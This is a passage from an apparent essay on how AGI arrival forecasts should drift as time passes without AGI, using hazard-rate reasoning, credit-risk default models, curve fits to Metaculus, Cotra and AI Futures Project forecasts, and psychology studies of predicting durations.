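| 2x (no growth) | May 2029 | May 2029 |

The uncertainty makes no difference in the bottom row, because if the speed-up does not grow, no new level gets tested and the forecaster cannot rule anything out.

If a forecaster is certain of the growth trend and unsure only of the level AGI requires, each date corresponds to one candidate level, and the hazard is the chance that the next stretch of progress contains the required level. A year of on-trend progress without AGI then moves the forecast exactly as far as non-arrival alone would, because the forecaster already knew what the progress would be.

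If AI systems pass a candidate level and AGI does not arrive, that alone can only raise the estimate of what AGI requires. But forecasters also see what the systems can do at the levels they reach, and this can lower the estimate. Before adopting the speed-up method, the AI Futures Project relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI system completes with a given reliability. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, the cut alone brings his forecast for Automated Coder forward by about six months.

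Lifland's estimate of the same requirement was about 125 years at the start of 2026, according to an exchange between the AI Futures Project and its readers. Going from one year to 125 requires seven doublings, which would take AI systems more than two and a half years even at a doubling time of four and a half months. A forecaster who considered the whole range plausible would therefore learn a lot from each year in which progress stayed on trend but no Automated Coder arrived. Lifland and colleagues now prefer the speed-up method, partly because they are much less uncertain about the speed-up that Automated Coder requires. Using that method also implies a smaller drift in the forecast when progress is on trend.

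### Thresholds and surprises in credit risk

Economists who study corporate debt have long used two kinds of model that differ in the same way. In a structural model, a company defaults when the value of its assets falls to a threshold. In a reduced-form model, default comes as a surprise, at some hazard rate. Jarrow and Protter (2004), in *Structural Versus Reduced Form Models*, trace the difference to what the modeller knows. Structural models assume the modeller knows what the company's managers know, including everything about its assets and debts, which usually makes the time of default predictable. Reduced-form models assume the modeller has only the information available to the market.

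Duffie and Lando (2001), in *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information*, showed that an event triggered by crossing a threshold has a hazard, a chance of happening at any moment, for observers who don't know exactly how close the threshold is. In their example, the owners of a company will close it if its assets fall to 78. An exact report a year ago put the assets at 86.3, and the latest report gives the same figure. If the latest report is also exact, the chance of default within a year is about 2.9%. If it has a typical error of 10%, the chance is about 6.7%, because the assets may already be much closer to 78 than the report shows.

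The difference matters most over short periods. When investors can see the assets exactly, the chance of default in the next stretch of time shrinks much faster than the stretch itself, so the hazard is zero for as long as the company is above the threshold. With noisy reports, Duffie and Lando proved that the hazard is

½ × σ² × f′

where σ is the volatility of the assets and f′ is the slope, at the threshold, of the investors' probability density for the current value of the assets (on a logarithmic scale).

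They explain the formula by letting a company's assets move up or down by σ√h in each short step of length h. Only a company within one step of the threshold can default in the next step. The density is zero at the threshold and rises from there with slope f′, so the chance of being one step away is about f′ × σ√h × σ√h, or f′σ²h. Half of those companies move down and default, and dividing by h gives a hazard of f′σ²/2.

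The estimates of AI's coding speed-up are much noisier than these company reports. A forecaster who is certain that 20x is enough, but cannot tell whether today's speed-up is 2x or 4x, should think Automated Coder may be closer than it appears. Once 20x seems within reach on the higher estimate, each month that passes without Automated Coder is evidence for the lower estimate, and the forecast date should move later even if the measurements stay on trend.

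In *Default compensator, incomplete information, and the term structure of credit spreads*, Giesecke (2001) considered the opposite case, in which investors see the assets perfectly but do not know the threshold. Default is then completely unpredictable. Yet investors demand extra interest for default risk over the shortest periods only when the assets are at a historic low and the company is quite risky. If the assets have been lower before without a default, the threshold must be below that earlier low.

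Non-arrival rules out candidate levels for AGI in the same way. Investors face the risk of default only when a company's assets reach a new low, which is rare because assets rise and fall. AI capability on a steady trend is always at a new high, so the AI forecaster faces a continuous hazard of arrival. This hazard falls to zero if capability stalls and returns when capability passes its old record. In practice, capability rises in steps as companies release new models. *Intensity Process for a Pure Jump Lévy Structural Model with Incomplete Information* (2014) covers the similar case of a company whose assets move in jumps towards an unknown threshold. In that case, the hazard depends on the path the assets have taken.

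### Signals that fail to appear

Forecasters often expect a particular sign to appear first if AGI is close. The absence of that sign, like the absence of AGI itself, is evidence that AGI will arrive later.

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. Later that year, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered these to about 15% and 45%. AI progress had not slowed down, as the length of METR's tasks that AI systems could complete half the time had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. But Greenblatt had thought it quite plausible that progress would be much faster, with that length already at eight hours, and this had not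 happened.

Greenblatt lowered his forecast from 25% to 15% mostly because he ruled out a path to early automation that began with a burst of progress in 2025. Elapsed time alone cannot explain the drop, since that would require him to have given about a 12% chance that full automation would arrive in the few months between the two forecasts.

As a made-up example, suppose he had given very fast progress in 2025 a 25% chance, and had thought full automation by 2029 was 55% likely with it and 15% likely without it. His overall probability of full automation by 2029 would have been 25%. That forecast would rise by 30 percentage points if the fast progress came and fall by 10 if it did not. The expected change is zero, but a fall is three times as likely as a rise.

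Greenblatt also saw a reason to shorten his forecast. Progress on or slightly above trend made it less likely that AI had reached a plateau soon after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He thought this could reasonably raise the chance of full automation by 2033, but not by enough to outweigh the lack of a burst of very fast progress. Whether the same observations were good or bad news therefore depended on whether he compared them with a plateau or with the burst he had hoped for.

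The absence of a signal should count for more if the signal was very likely to appear under fast progress. A reader objected that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, GPT-5 would probably have been unimpressive even if AI research was moving very fast, so it should not have changed the forecast much. This objection applies less to the METR trend, which covers many models from several companies.

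The fast progress came a few months later. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. That is higher than the forecast he made at the start of 2025 for the same date, even though more than a year of that period had passed.

Missing signals can also push a forecast later while AGI itself is still impossible. Suppose someone expects AGI exactly two years after some other breakthrough, which has a constant hazard. AGI has no chance of arriving this year, so its non-arrival rules out nothing. But each year without the breakthrough moves the expected dates of both the breakthrough and AGI one year later. Someone who gives AGI no chance in the next five years can therefore have good reason to move its date later during those years, provided they can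 name something else that might have happened and didn't.

### When learning brings the date earlier

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend are rarely sure that it will hold. Suppose one who uses the speed-up model gives an 80% chance that growth will stay on trend and a 20% chance that it will stop for a year and then resume. The mean date is then 2.4 months later than the trend implies. There is an 80% chance that a year of on-trend growth will rule out the stall and move the mean date 2.4 months earlier, and a 20% chance that a stall will move it 9.6 months later.

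Lewis illustrated this kind of predictable revision with the French presidential election of 2022. Someone who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning should expect the next piece of evidence to favour him, since most of what they know already does. If it does, they might raise their estimate to 63%. Evidence against Macron would be more surprising, so it might move their estimate further, down to 54%. The expected change is zero if the favourable evidence has a two-thirds chance of appearing. Someone who went on to learn everything would have a 60% chance of ending up at 100% and a 40% chance of ending up at 0%, so their estimate is more likely to rise than fall.

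When a forecast has a long late tail, learning usually moves the mean earlier, while time passing without AGI moves it later. To see which effect is larger, suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AGI is easy, with a hazard of 20% a year, and a 30% chance that it is hard, with a hazard of 2% a year. AGI does not arrive in the first year, but the forecaster sees one sign of how hard it is. If the sign is right 60% of the time, it has a 60% chance of suggesting that AGI is easy when it is easy, and a 40% chance when it is hard.

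| What happens in the first year | Mean date | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting forecast | year 18.5 | year 5.5 |
| No AGI and no sign | year 21.3 | year 7.0 |
| No AGI, good sign (right 60% of the time) | year 17.5 | year 6.1 |
| No AGI, good sign (right 70% of the time) | year 14.1 | year 5.5 |
| No AGI, bad sign (right 60% of the time) | year 25.6 | year 8.5 |
| No AGI, bad sign (right 70% of the time) | year 30.5 | year 11.4 |

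A good sign is slightly more likely than a bad one, at 53% or 56% depending on how reliable the signs are. If the sign is right 60% of the time, the most likely outcome is that the mean date moves a year earlier and the median date moves about half a year later. A good sign makes the hard case less likely, and that case affects the mean far more than the median because its average wait is 50 years.

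A good sign needs to be right about 57% of the time to cancel the elapsed year's effect on the mean, but about 70% of the time to cancel its effect on the median. Elapsed time is therefore more likely to outweigh a good sign in published AGI forecasts, which are mostly medians, than in Lewis's argument about means. It is also more likely to do so when the forecaster gives AGI a substantial chance of arriving this year, since its non-arrival is then informative. When near-term arrival is almost impossible, as in the speed-up model in 2026, elapsed time has very little effect and even weak evidence about the trend can outweigh it.

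New information can more easily shorten a forecaster's median when AGI depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose two steps must happen in sequence, each with a constant hazard and a mean of five years. The median is 3.5 years for each step but 8.4 years for both together, because either one might take very long. A forecaster who learns that the first step will take 3.5 years should shorten the overall median to 6.9 years, even though 3.5 years is the median for that step.

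Greenblatt described this effect in his own forecasts. He had been unsure, among other things, when time horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially. By early 2026 he thought this had happened for some coding tasks, somewhat earlier than his median. But he said his timelines would have shortened even if it had happened right at the median, because they included a slow tail for many separate factors. A year in which everything goes as expected can therefore move such a forecaster's date earlier.

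The table also shows that the forecast widens after bad news. The mean starts 13 years later than the median, and this gap shrinks to about 9 years after the more reliable good sign and grows to 19 years after the more reliable bad one. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should make it more certain about when Automated Coder will arrive. The project replied that it should on average, and probably would if the date moved earlier or stayed the same. It said uncertainty might increase if the date moved later, partly because the probability would spread over more years and partly because computing power and research staff grow more slowly further into the future.

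### When developers slow down on purpose

If researchers try as hard as they can for a year and do not build AGI, that is some evidence that AGI is hard to build. If they stop work for the year, the lack of AGI is no evidence of difficulty, but the forecast date should still move a year later because the remaining work will start a year later.

A partial slowdown combines the two effects. Let f be the year's progress as a fraction of what full speed would have produced, and let D be the forecaster's usual drift for a year at full speed. If work then returns to full speed, the date moves later by roughly

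(1 − f) + f × D

years. The first term is lost time. The second is the survival update, which applies only to the work that developers did.

| Speed during the year | Usual drift 0 | Usual drift 0.5 | Usual drift 1 | Usual drift 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Half speed | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Complete halt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A one-year halt moves every forecaster's date one year later. A forecaster who follows Laplace's rule would move the date by more after a year of failed effort, because the failure would also make AGI look harder. A year of full-speed progress would not move the date at all for a forecaster who extrapolates to a known level, so the halt causes a larger delay. If this forecaster treated a planned halt as a technical stall, they would also lower their expectations of future growth for no reason and lengthen the forecast too much.

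The slowdowns of 2026 were too small to change much. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Other research continued, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. That is about 6% of six weeks' progress, so f stayed close to one and the delay does not explain why AGI did not arrive in 2026.

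Longer-lasting rules would have more effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Lifland's modelling suggests that if this began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Their estimates were 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

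Whether a forecaster should add such delays to a published date depends on what the date assumes. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have forecast when AI milestones would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible. A new waiting period should not change these forecasts, even though it delays the milestone itself. If developers slow down and a milestone does not arrive by the forecast date, the forecast may still have been right.

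Before August, the same forecasters had not settled this question. Their documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but they had given the matter little thought, and some explicitly assumed full speed. A forecaster who switched from allowing for slowdowns to assuming full speed would publish an earlier date without learning anything about AI. Greenblatt's forecasts fall in between, since they include ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI. He said that leaving it out might be a mistake.

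## Estimating the baseline drift of published AGI forecasts

The percentile rule requires the probability that a forecast assigned to AGI arriving in the period that has just passed, but forecasters rarely publish it. Most give a median and perhaps two other percentiles, so anyone applying the rule has to fit a curve to those percentiles and read the probability from it.

1. Write down the event and any condition the forecaster attached to it.
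2. Find the date on which the forecaster held the forecast, and measure every percentile as a waiting time from that date.
3. Collect at least three percentiles, including the earliest available.
4. Fit two or more distributions with different shapes.
5. Read off p, the percentage chance that each curve gives to the coming year.
6. Find the date at percentile 50 + p/2 on the same curve. The distance from the old median to that date is the baseline drift for the year.
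7. Report the range across the curves.

"No news" has its narrowest meaning throughout, non-arrival alone.

The first step matters because forecasts labelled "AGI" often concern different events. *Forecasting AGI*, a post comparing Metaculus with the prediction market site Manifold, suggests that the two sites' forecasts may differ because their definitions do. Manifold's question was about AI that could in theory "perform any intellectual task that a human being can". The post describes this as more subjective than Metaculus's criteria but closer to a real definition of AGI. Subtracting the drift in forecasts of one event from a revision to a forecast of another would be meaningless.

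Fitting curves to other people's forecasts is an established practice. Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution (a flexible family that includes the constant hazard as a special case) to each forecast in a review of AI timelines so that the forecasts could be combined. The approach was inspired by AI Impacts' surveys of experts. One curve per forecast is enough to find a combined median but not to estimate drift, because two curves can match at every published percentile and still give different probabilities of AGI arriving in the next twelve months.

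### Metaculus in mid-2026

In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with quartiles at 26 March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,900 people had contributed. The figures were online by 26 July and date from after 15 May, because Metaculus already listed as resolved a question about Italian gas storage on 15 May. A date before 10 July seems more likely, because Metaculus gave that day as the lower quartile for the launch of a Manhattan-style AGI project, and a current forecast should not have a quartile in the past, though out-of-date entries can leave one there.

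Counted from 26 July, the lower quartile is 1.67 years away, the median 4.29 and the upper quartile 10.2. In a lognormal distribution, each quartile lies 0.6745 standard deviations from the median on a logarithmic scale, so

σ = ln(10.2/1.67) / (2 × 0.6745) ≈ 1.34

The first year ends ln(4.29)/1.34 ≈ 1.08 standard deviations below the median, which gives it a 14% chance of containing the event. By the percentile rule, the new median is the old 57th percentile, which is 0.176 standard deviations above the old median:

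4.29 × e^(1.34 × 0.176) ≈ 5.43 years

The median should therefore move 1.1 years later, to the end of 2031. Other curves with the same median and about the same ratio between the quartiles give larger shifts.

| Curve, counted from 26 July 2026 | Chance in the first year | Median moves later by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lognormal | 14% | 1.1 years |
| Log-logistic (similar, with a heavier tail) | 15% | 1.2 years |
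| Weibull | 18% | 1.4 years |
| Gamma | 18% | 1.5 years |
| Straight lines between the quartiles | 15% | 1.8 years |

The Weibull and gamma curves that fit these quartiles have a hazard that starts at its highest and then falls. The lognormal's hazard starts at zero, so it puts less probability in the first year. Straight lines give a first-year chance close to the lognormal's but a much larger drift, because they put less probability just after the median. They spread 25 points evenly over the six years after the November 2030 median, or 4.2 points a year, whereas the lognormal has about 7 points a year just after the median and fewer later. Few forecasters would expect the yearly probability to drop suddenly at their own median and then stay level for six years, so the straight-line drift of 1.8 years is probably too high.

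If the snapshot dates from mid-May, every wait is about ten weeks longer. The lognormal then gives a 12% chance in the first year and a drift of 0.95 years, while straight lines give a drift of 1.6 years. So the uncertain date changes the estimated drift by about two months, much less than the choice of curve does.

An older snapshot helps to choose between the curves. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 4 April 2030, quartiles at October 2026 and April 2038, and a 1.7% chance of a date after 2199. With those quartiles, a lognormal curve puts 1.1% after 2199 and a log-logistic curve 2.3%, while Weibull and gamma curves put less than 0.01% there. This favours the lognormal and log-logistic curves, which have the smaller drift, but the evidence is not decisive. Some of the 1.7% may come from people who think AGI will never arrive,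 and a curve that fits the forecast well for the distant future may still fit it badly for the next year.

The February 2025 forecast had a larger drift than the 2026 one, at 1.7 years with the lognormal and 2.4 with straight lines. Its median was less than a year further away, but its upper quartile was three years further away, so its probability was spread more thinly after the median. A list of related forecasts beside Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) shows that by 30 October 2025 the general AI question had a median of June 2033 and quartiles at October 2028 and June 2045. That implies a drift of 1.1 years with the lognormal and 2.0 with straight lines. The drift therefore has to be recalculated for each forecast, even when the question and the crowd stay the same.

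By all of these figures, a Metaculus median that does not change for a year has shortened by roughly a year or more relative to its baseline.

### Cotra's forecast of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast a median arrival date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2036. Her later post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* lists her earlier probabilities as 10% by around 2032 and 60% by around 2064.

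A lognormal curve through the 15% and 50% points implies about a 1 in 100,000 chance of AGI arriving in the first two years, so the median should not have moved by late 2022. Linear interpolation spreads the first 10 percentage points evenly over the years to 2032, which implies a 1.8% chance for the first two years. If AGI does not arrive in that time, the new median is the old 50.9th percentile. The next 10 percentage points after 2050 take 14 years, so the median moves 1.2 years later.

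Neither answer is very believable. The lognormal almost completely rules out surprises, and the straight lines treat 2021 as just as likely as 2031, although Cotra put little probability in the first few years. Her 2020 model falls between them, with a 5.2% chance that training such a system would become affordable by 2028, which is only a precondition for building one. If the hazard rises in proportion to time and the cumulative probability reaches 5.2% by 2028, the first two years hold about 0.4%. The median then moves by one to three months, depending on whether the probability just after 2050 stays at its earlier 2.5 points a year or drops to 0.7, the average for the following 14 years.

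So two years without transformative AI should have moved Cotra's median by at most a few tenths of a year, which is small enough to mostly ignore when comparing her 2020 forecast with a revision made two years later.

The forecast should hardly move in its first two years, but its median should become about ten years later over the first fifteen or so. If transformative AI has still not arrived by 2036, the forecast must drop the 15% probability it gave to arrival by then, and its new median should be the original 57.5th percentile, around 2060.

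### The AI Futures Project in 2026

Forecasts with medians only months or a few years away may leave the least room for drift. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts are a good test of this because Lifland and colleagues published 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for three people. All three forecast when Automated Coder will arrive, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

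| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A lognormal with σ of about 0.85 fits Kokotajlo's three dates almost exactly. His ranges below come from a lognormal and a log-logistic. The other two forecasts have a late tail too long for any single lognormal, so their ranges come from two half-lognormals joined at the median and from a Burr distribution, a smooth curve with enough free parameters to pass through all three points.

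| Forecaster | Chance in the first year | Drift over the first quarter | Drift over the first year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | 39–40% | about half a month | 0.6–0.7 years |
| Halstead | 26% | about 3 months | 1.5–1.9 years |
| Lifland | 13–14% | half a month to a month | 1.0–1.5 years |

Of the forecasters, Kokotajlo gave by far the highest chance of an Automated Coder arriving in the first year, yet his forecast has the smallest drift over that year. If it did not arrive, he would lose 40 percentage points of probability, but so much of the rest falls in 2028 that his median would move only to about July of that year. Halstead would lose fewer points, but his median would move about twice as far because his remaining probability is spread over decades.

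Straight-line interpolation is only reasonable between percentiles that are fairly close together. It does not work for a forecast like Lifland's, where it would spread 40 percentage points of probability evenly from 2030 to 2070. Losing 13 points in the first year would then move the median by about six and a half years.

#### The November forecast

These forecasts lasted less than three months. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On 10 November they published new forecasts for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

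All the forecasters now thought this would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their methods gave medians ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from running the project's full model and keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May gave later dates because it implied slower growth. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste (its judgment about which research to pursue) gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Extrapolating the recent gain in AI's research speed-up per point on a capability index gave July or December 2027. The latest median came from extrapolating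 the speed-ups that AI company staff report in their own work.

The drift depends on a forecast's spread as well as its median, so the table gives results for two spreads. The narrow one uses Kokotajlo's σ from August, and the broad one uses the σ of 1.34 from Metaculus's mid-2026 forecast, which puts the upper quartile about two and a half times as far away as the median.

| Median on 10 November 2026 | Chance by 10 February 2027 | Drift over that quarter, narrow | Drift over that quarter, broad |
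| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2027 | 47–48% | 2.3 months | 4.4 months |
| September 2027 | 8–18% | 0.9 months | 3.7 months |
| December 2027 | 4–13% | 0.6 months | 3.4 months |
| Mid-2028 | 1–8% | 0.3 months | 2.8 months |

For a median in the second half of 2027, one uneventful quarter should move the date by between three weeks and four months. The figures for narrow forecasts are probably better for Kokotajlo, whose August forecast had that spread. Lifland and Halstead had much broader forecasts in August, and if they kept long tails in November, their medians should move by amounts closer to those in the last column.

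Later quarters without a Superhuman AI Researcher delay the forecast more than earlier ones. With the narrow spread and a median of September 2027, the first such quarter makes the median 0.9 months later, the second adds 2.6 months and the third adds 3.2. By August 2027 the median would be about April 2028, even if the forecaster had learned only that no Superhuman AI Researcher had arrived.

For white-collar automation, the published forecast is the chance of arrival by a fixed date, which should fall as time passes without arrival. If the hazard is constant, one uneventful quarter would lower a 35% chance of arrival before 2028 to 29%, and a 65% chance to 56%. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, they would fall only to 34% and 63%. A forecaster who still said 65% in February 2027 would have seen some evidence for earlier arrival, a little if the hazard is rising and a substantial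 amount if it is constant.

Some forecasts give approximate probabilities in words. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without any slowdown. If the first phrase means 45% and the second means a 20% chance of no arrival by then, the median is late February 2028. If 2027 passed without an arrival, those 45 points would be removed and the median would move to the old 72.5th percentile, in mid-October 2028, a drift of nearly eight months over a little more than a year.

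#### The no-slowdown condition

The November forecast does not estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive if companies or governments hold development back. This matters for the drift because a quarter of deliberately slowed development removes less probability than the amount used in the table.

Some slowdowns under discussion are larger than those adopted so far. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift computing power from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. If companies adopted such a cap, a published forecast that assumes full speed could stay at 2027 while the date people should expect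 moved to 2028. Anyone who subtracted the ordinary baseline drift from that one-year difference and treated the rest as evidence about AI would be misreading the effect of a policy change.

### Why breadth matters more than distance

The distance to a forecast's median is a poor guide to its drift. Cotra's median was 29 years away and should have moved by very little, while Halstead's was less than two and a half years away and should move by more than a year and a half. But Kokotajlo's was even closer, and his drift is less than half of Halstead's. The next table separates distance from breadth by applying the same calculation to lognormal forecasts. Breadth is the upper quartile's distance divided by the median's.

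| Distance to the median | Upper quartile 1.4 times as far | 2 times as far | 2.75 times as far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 30 years | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Each entry is the forecast's drift, in years, over its first year. A long forecast has almost no baseline drift if it gives the near future very little probability, as Cotra's did. A broad forecast can drift by a year or more even when its median is a decade away, because it puts more probability in the coming year and less just after the median than a narrow forecast does.

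A short forecast with a narrow spread also drifts little at first. The forecaster is confident that AGI is close, but not that it is imminent, so the forecast drifts mainly once the months in which they expected AGI start to pass without it.

### How much depends on the next twelve months

Metaculus's 2026 forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 20 months. The published figures don't show how much of that 25% fell in the first year, so the first-year probability could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. If the years after the median still follow the lognormal curve, the drift depends on the first-year probability as follows.

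| Chance of arrival in the first year | Median moves later by |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.4 years |
| 10% | 0.8 years |
| 14% (lognormal fit) | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 1.7 years |
| 25% | 2.3 years |

Each extra percentage point adds about a month, so the missing number matters more than the exact date of the snapshot, and at least as much as the choice among ordinary curves, which all gave between 14% and 18%. These curves agree partly because they are all smooth. If a crowd considered AGI impossible within a year but quite likely soon after, its curve would not be smooth, and its drift could be close to zero.

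If the probability a forecast gave to the period that passed without AGI is off by one percentage point, the new median moves by the time the forecast takes to accumulate half a percentage point around that date. That is about five days for Kokotajlo's August forecast, but between two and eight months for Cotra's 2020 forecast, because she spread her probability thinly around and after 2050. A forecast with a distant median usually drifts very little, but if its author actually gave the next two years 3% rather than 0.4%, the drift could grow from a month or two to more than a year.

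Forecasters do not always think hard about these small early probabilities. In 2022, Cotra gave a 10% chance by about 2026. A reader objected that this fitted badly with her later figures, which added only 5 points between 2026 and 2030. She replied that the 10% did look a bit too high and that she was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028, but that this kind of intuition was likely to change. A drift calculated from such a number can't be more precise than the number itself.

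The uncertainty is much smaller when published percentiles fall on both sides of the date one year ahead. In mid-2026 Metaculus also forecast a "weakly general" AI system, with a median of 3 September 2027 and quartiles at 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. One year from the snapshot falls between the lower quartile and the median, so the chance of arrival within that year is between 25% and 50%, and interpolation puts it at 42–49%. If the system does not arrive in that year, the new median falls slightly before the old upper quartile. The median should therefore move 1.8 to 2.1 years later, whether the interpolation is linear or logarithmic and whether the year starts in May or July.

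Forecasting sites could remove most of the guesswork by asking about each year separately. A Manifold user has done this by posting a market on whether AGI will arrive before each of the coming years. The price for the earliest year can be used directly in step five of the procedure, which otherwise requires an estimate from a fitted curve.

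## Checking whether forecasters adjust for elapsed time

Subtracting the baseline drift from a revision measures what a forecaster learned only if the forecaster adjusts for elapsed time, and some probably don't. Suppose someone's original forecast implied that their date should move half a year later for each uneventful year. Two years later, they give the same date because they haven't thought about it since. Subtracting the expected one year of drift from their revision of zero gives minus one year, which makes it look as if they saw evidence for earlier arrival when they learned nothing.

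Another forecaster answers "in 20 years" whenever anyone asks. A consistent forecaster can also keep AGI a constant number of years away, but this one does it from habit and has never thought about the hazard rate. After two years, their forecast date is two years later. If their distribution also implied half a year of drift per year, subtracting that one year of expected drift makes them look a year more pessimistic, again for no reason.

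Nobody seems to have run an experiment that settles how common these habits are among AGI forecasters, but psychologists have studied simpler versions of the problem.

### Predicting how long something will last

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from the part that had already passed. For example, a student might read that a caller had been on hold for 3 minutes and predict the whole wait, or that a man was 39 and predict how long he would live. Each student answered five such questions, each of which came in five versions with different elapsed amounts. The researchers then compared the median answer to each version with the best prediction from real records, such as life tables and the terms of 2,150 members of Congress.

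The best prediction depends on how the totals are distributed, and each kind of distribution has its own drift.

| What students predicted | Distribution of totals | Best prediction | Drift per unit elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life spans, film running times | Roughly a bell curve | Near the average at first, later a little above the elapsed time | Near 0, rising towards 1 |
| Terms in Congress, pharaohs' reigns | Erlang (many short, exponential tail) | Elapsed time plus a constant | 1 |
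| Film takings, poem lengths | Power law | A fixed multiple of the elapsed amount | 1.5 for film takings |

For five of the eight subjects analysed, the students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best predictions. The students did not apply one formula to every subject, and their answers did not fit a standard rule for someone who knows nothing about a process, which is to double its age. That rule gives the same drift of 2 as Laplace's rule.

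The pharaohs are the most useful case for AGI. The students knew little about ancient Egypt, and when Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 others for the typical length of a reign, the median answer was 30 years, which is far too long. Given that belief, the best prediction adds about 12 years to the time already served, and the students' answers were close to this. The records justify adding only 6.5 years. The students therefore predicted reigns that were too long, but they moved the predicted end later at the right rate, because adding any constant moves it one year later for each additional year served. An AGI forecaster could likewise be badly wrong about the date and still adjust it correctly as time passes.

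For time on hold, where the true distribution is disputed, people's answers fitted a power law in which each minute of waiting moves the predicted end 1.33 minutes later. Apparently, the longer people have waited, the longer they expect to keep waiting.

Some psychologists replied that each person may remember only a few examples of each kind of event, and that the crowd's median may look well informed because individual errors cancel. A later experiment used people's answers in one round to set the elapsed times in the next, and its results implied that individuals know more than they could learn from a few examples. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2011) ran five more experiments, reported in *Predicting the future as Bayesian inference*. The results again fitted their model and ruled out some simple rules of thumb.

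But in the 2006 study, different students read about the 3-minute and 23-minute waits, so no student had to revise an earlier answer. The results show that people answering a question for the first time take elapsed time into account, but not that someone who has already published a date will move it.

### Waiting while the clock runs

McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, tested 40 people in real time at a New Jersey shopping mall, giving them ten minutes to earn as much as they could. In each trial, a participant could wait an unpredictable amount of time for 15 cents, or take 1 cent and start again.

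Half of the participants (the uniform group) faced delays that were equally likely to be any length up to 12 seconds. The other half (the heavy-tailed group) faced delays that were under 3.6 seconds half the time, but between 15.9 and 90 seconds a quarter of the time. By the percentile rule, waiting 3.6 seconds without success should move the median arrival time from 6 seconds to 7.8 in the uniform group, and from 3.6 seconds to 15.9 in the heavy-tailed group. The uniform group should therefore always keep waiting, while the heavy-tailed group could earn the most by giving up after roughly 1.4 to 3.4 seconds.

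McGuire and Kable did not tell participants how the delays were distributed, but the groups began to behave differently within about a minute. Counting only the first 11 seconds of a delay, the median participant was willing to wait 9.7 seconds in the uniform group and 3.3 seconds in the heavy-tailed group. Their fuller account, *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience* (2012), reports that people also adjusted when the two conditions offered the same rate of reward. It argues that giving up on a reward after choosing to wait for it, which other researchers had seen as a failure of self-control, can be a sensible response to elapsed time.

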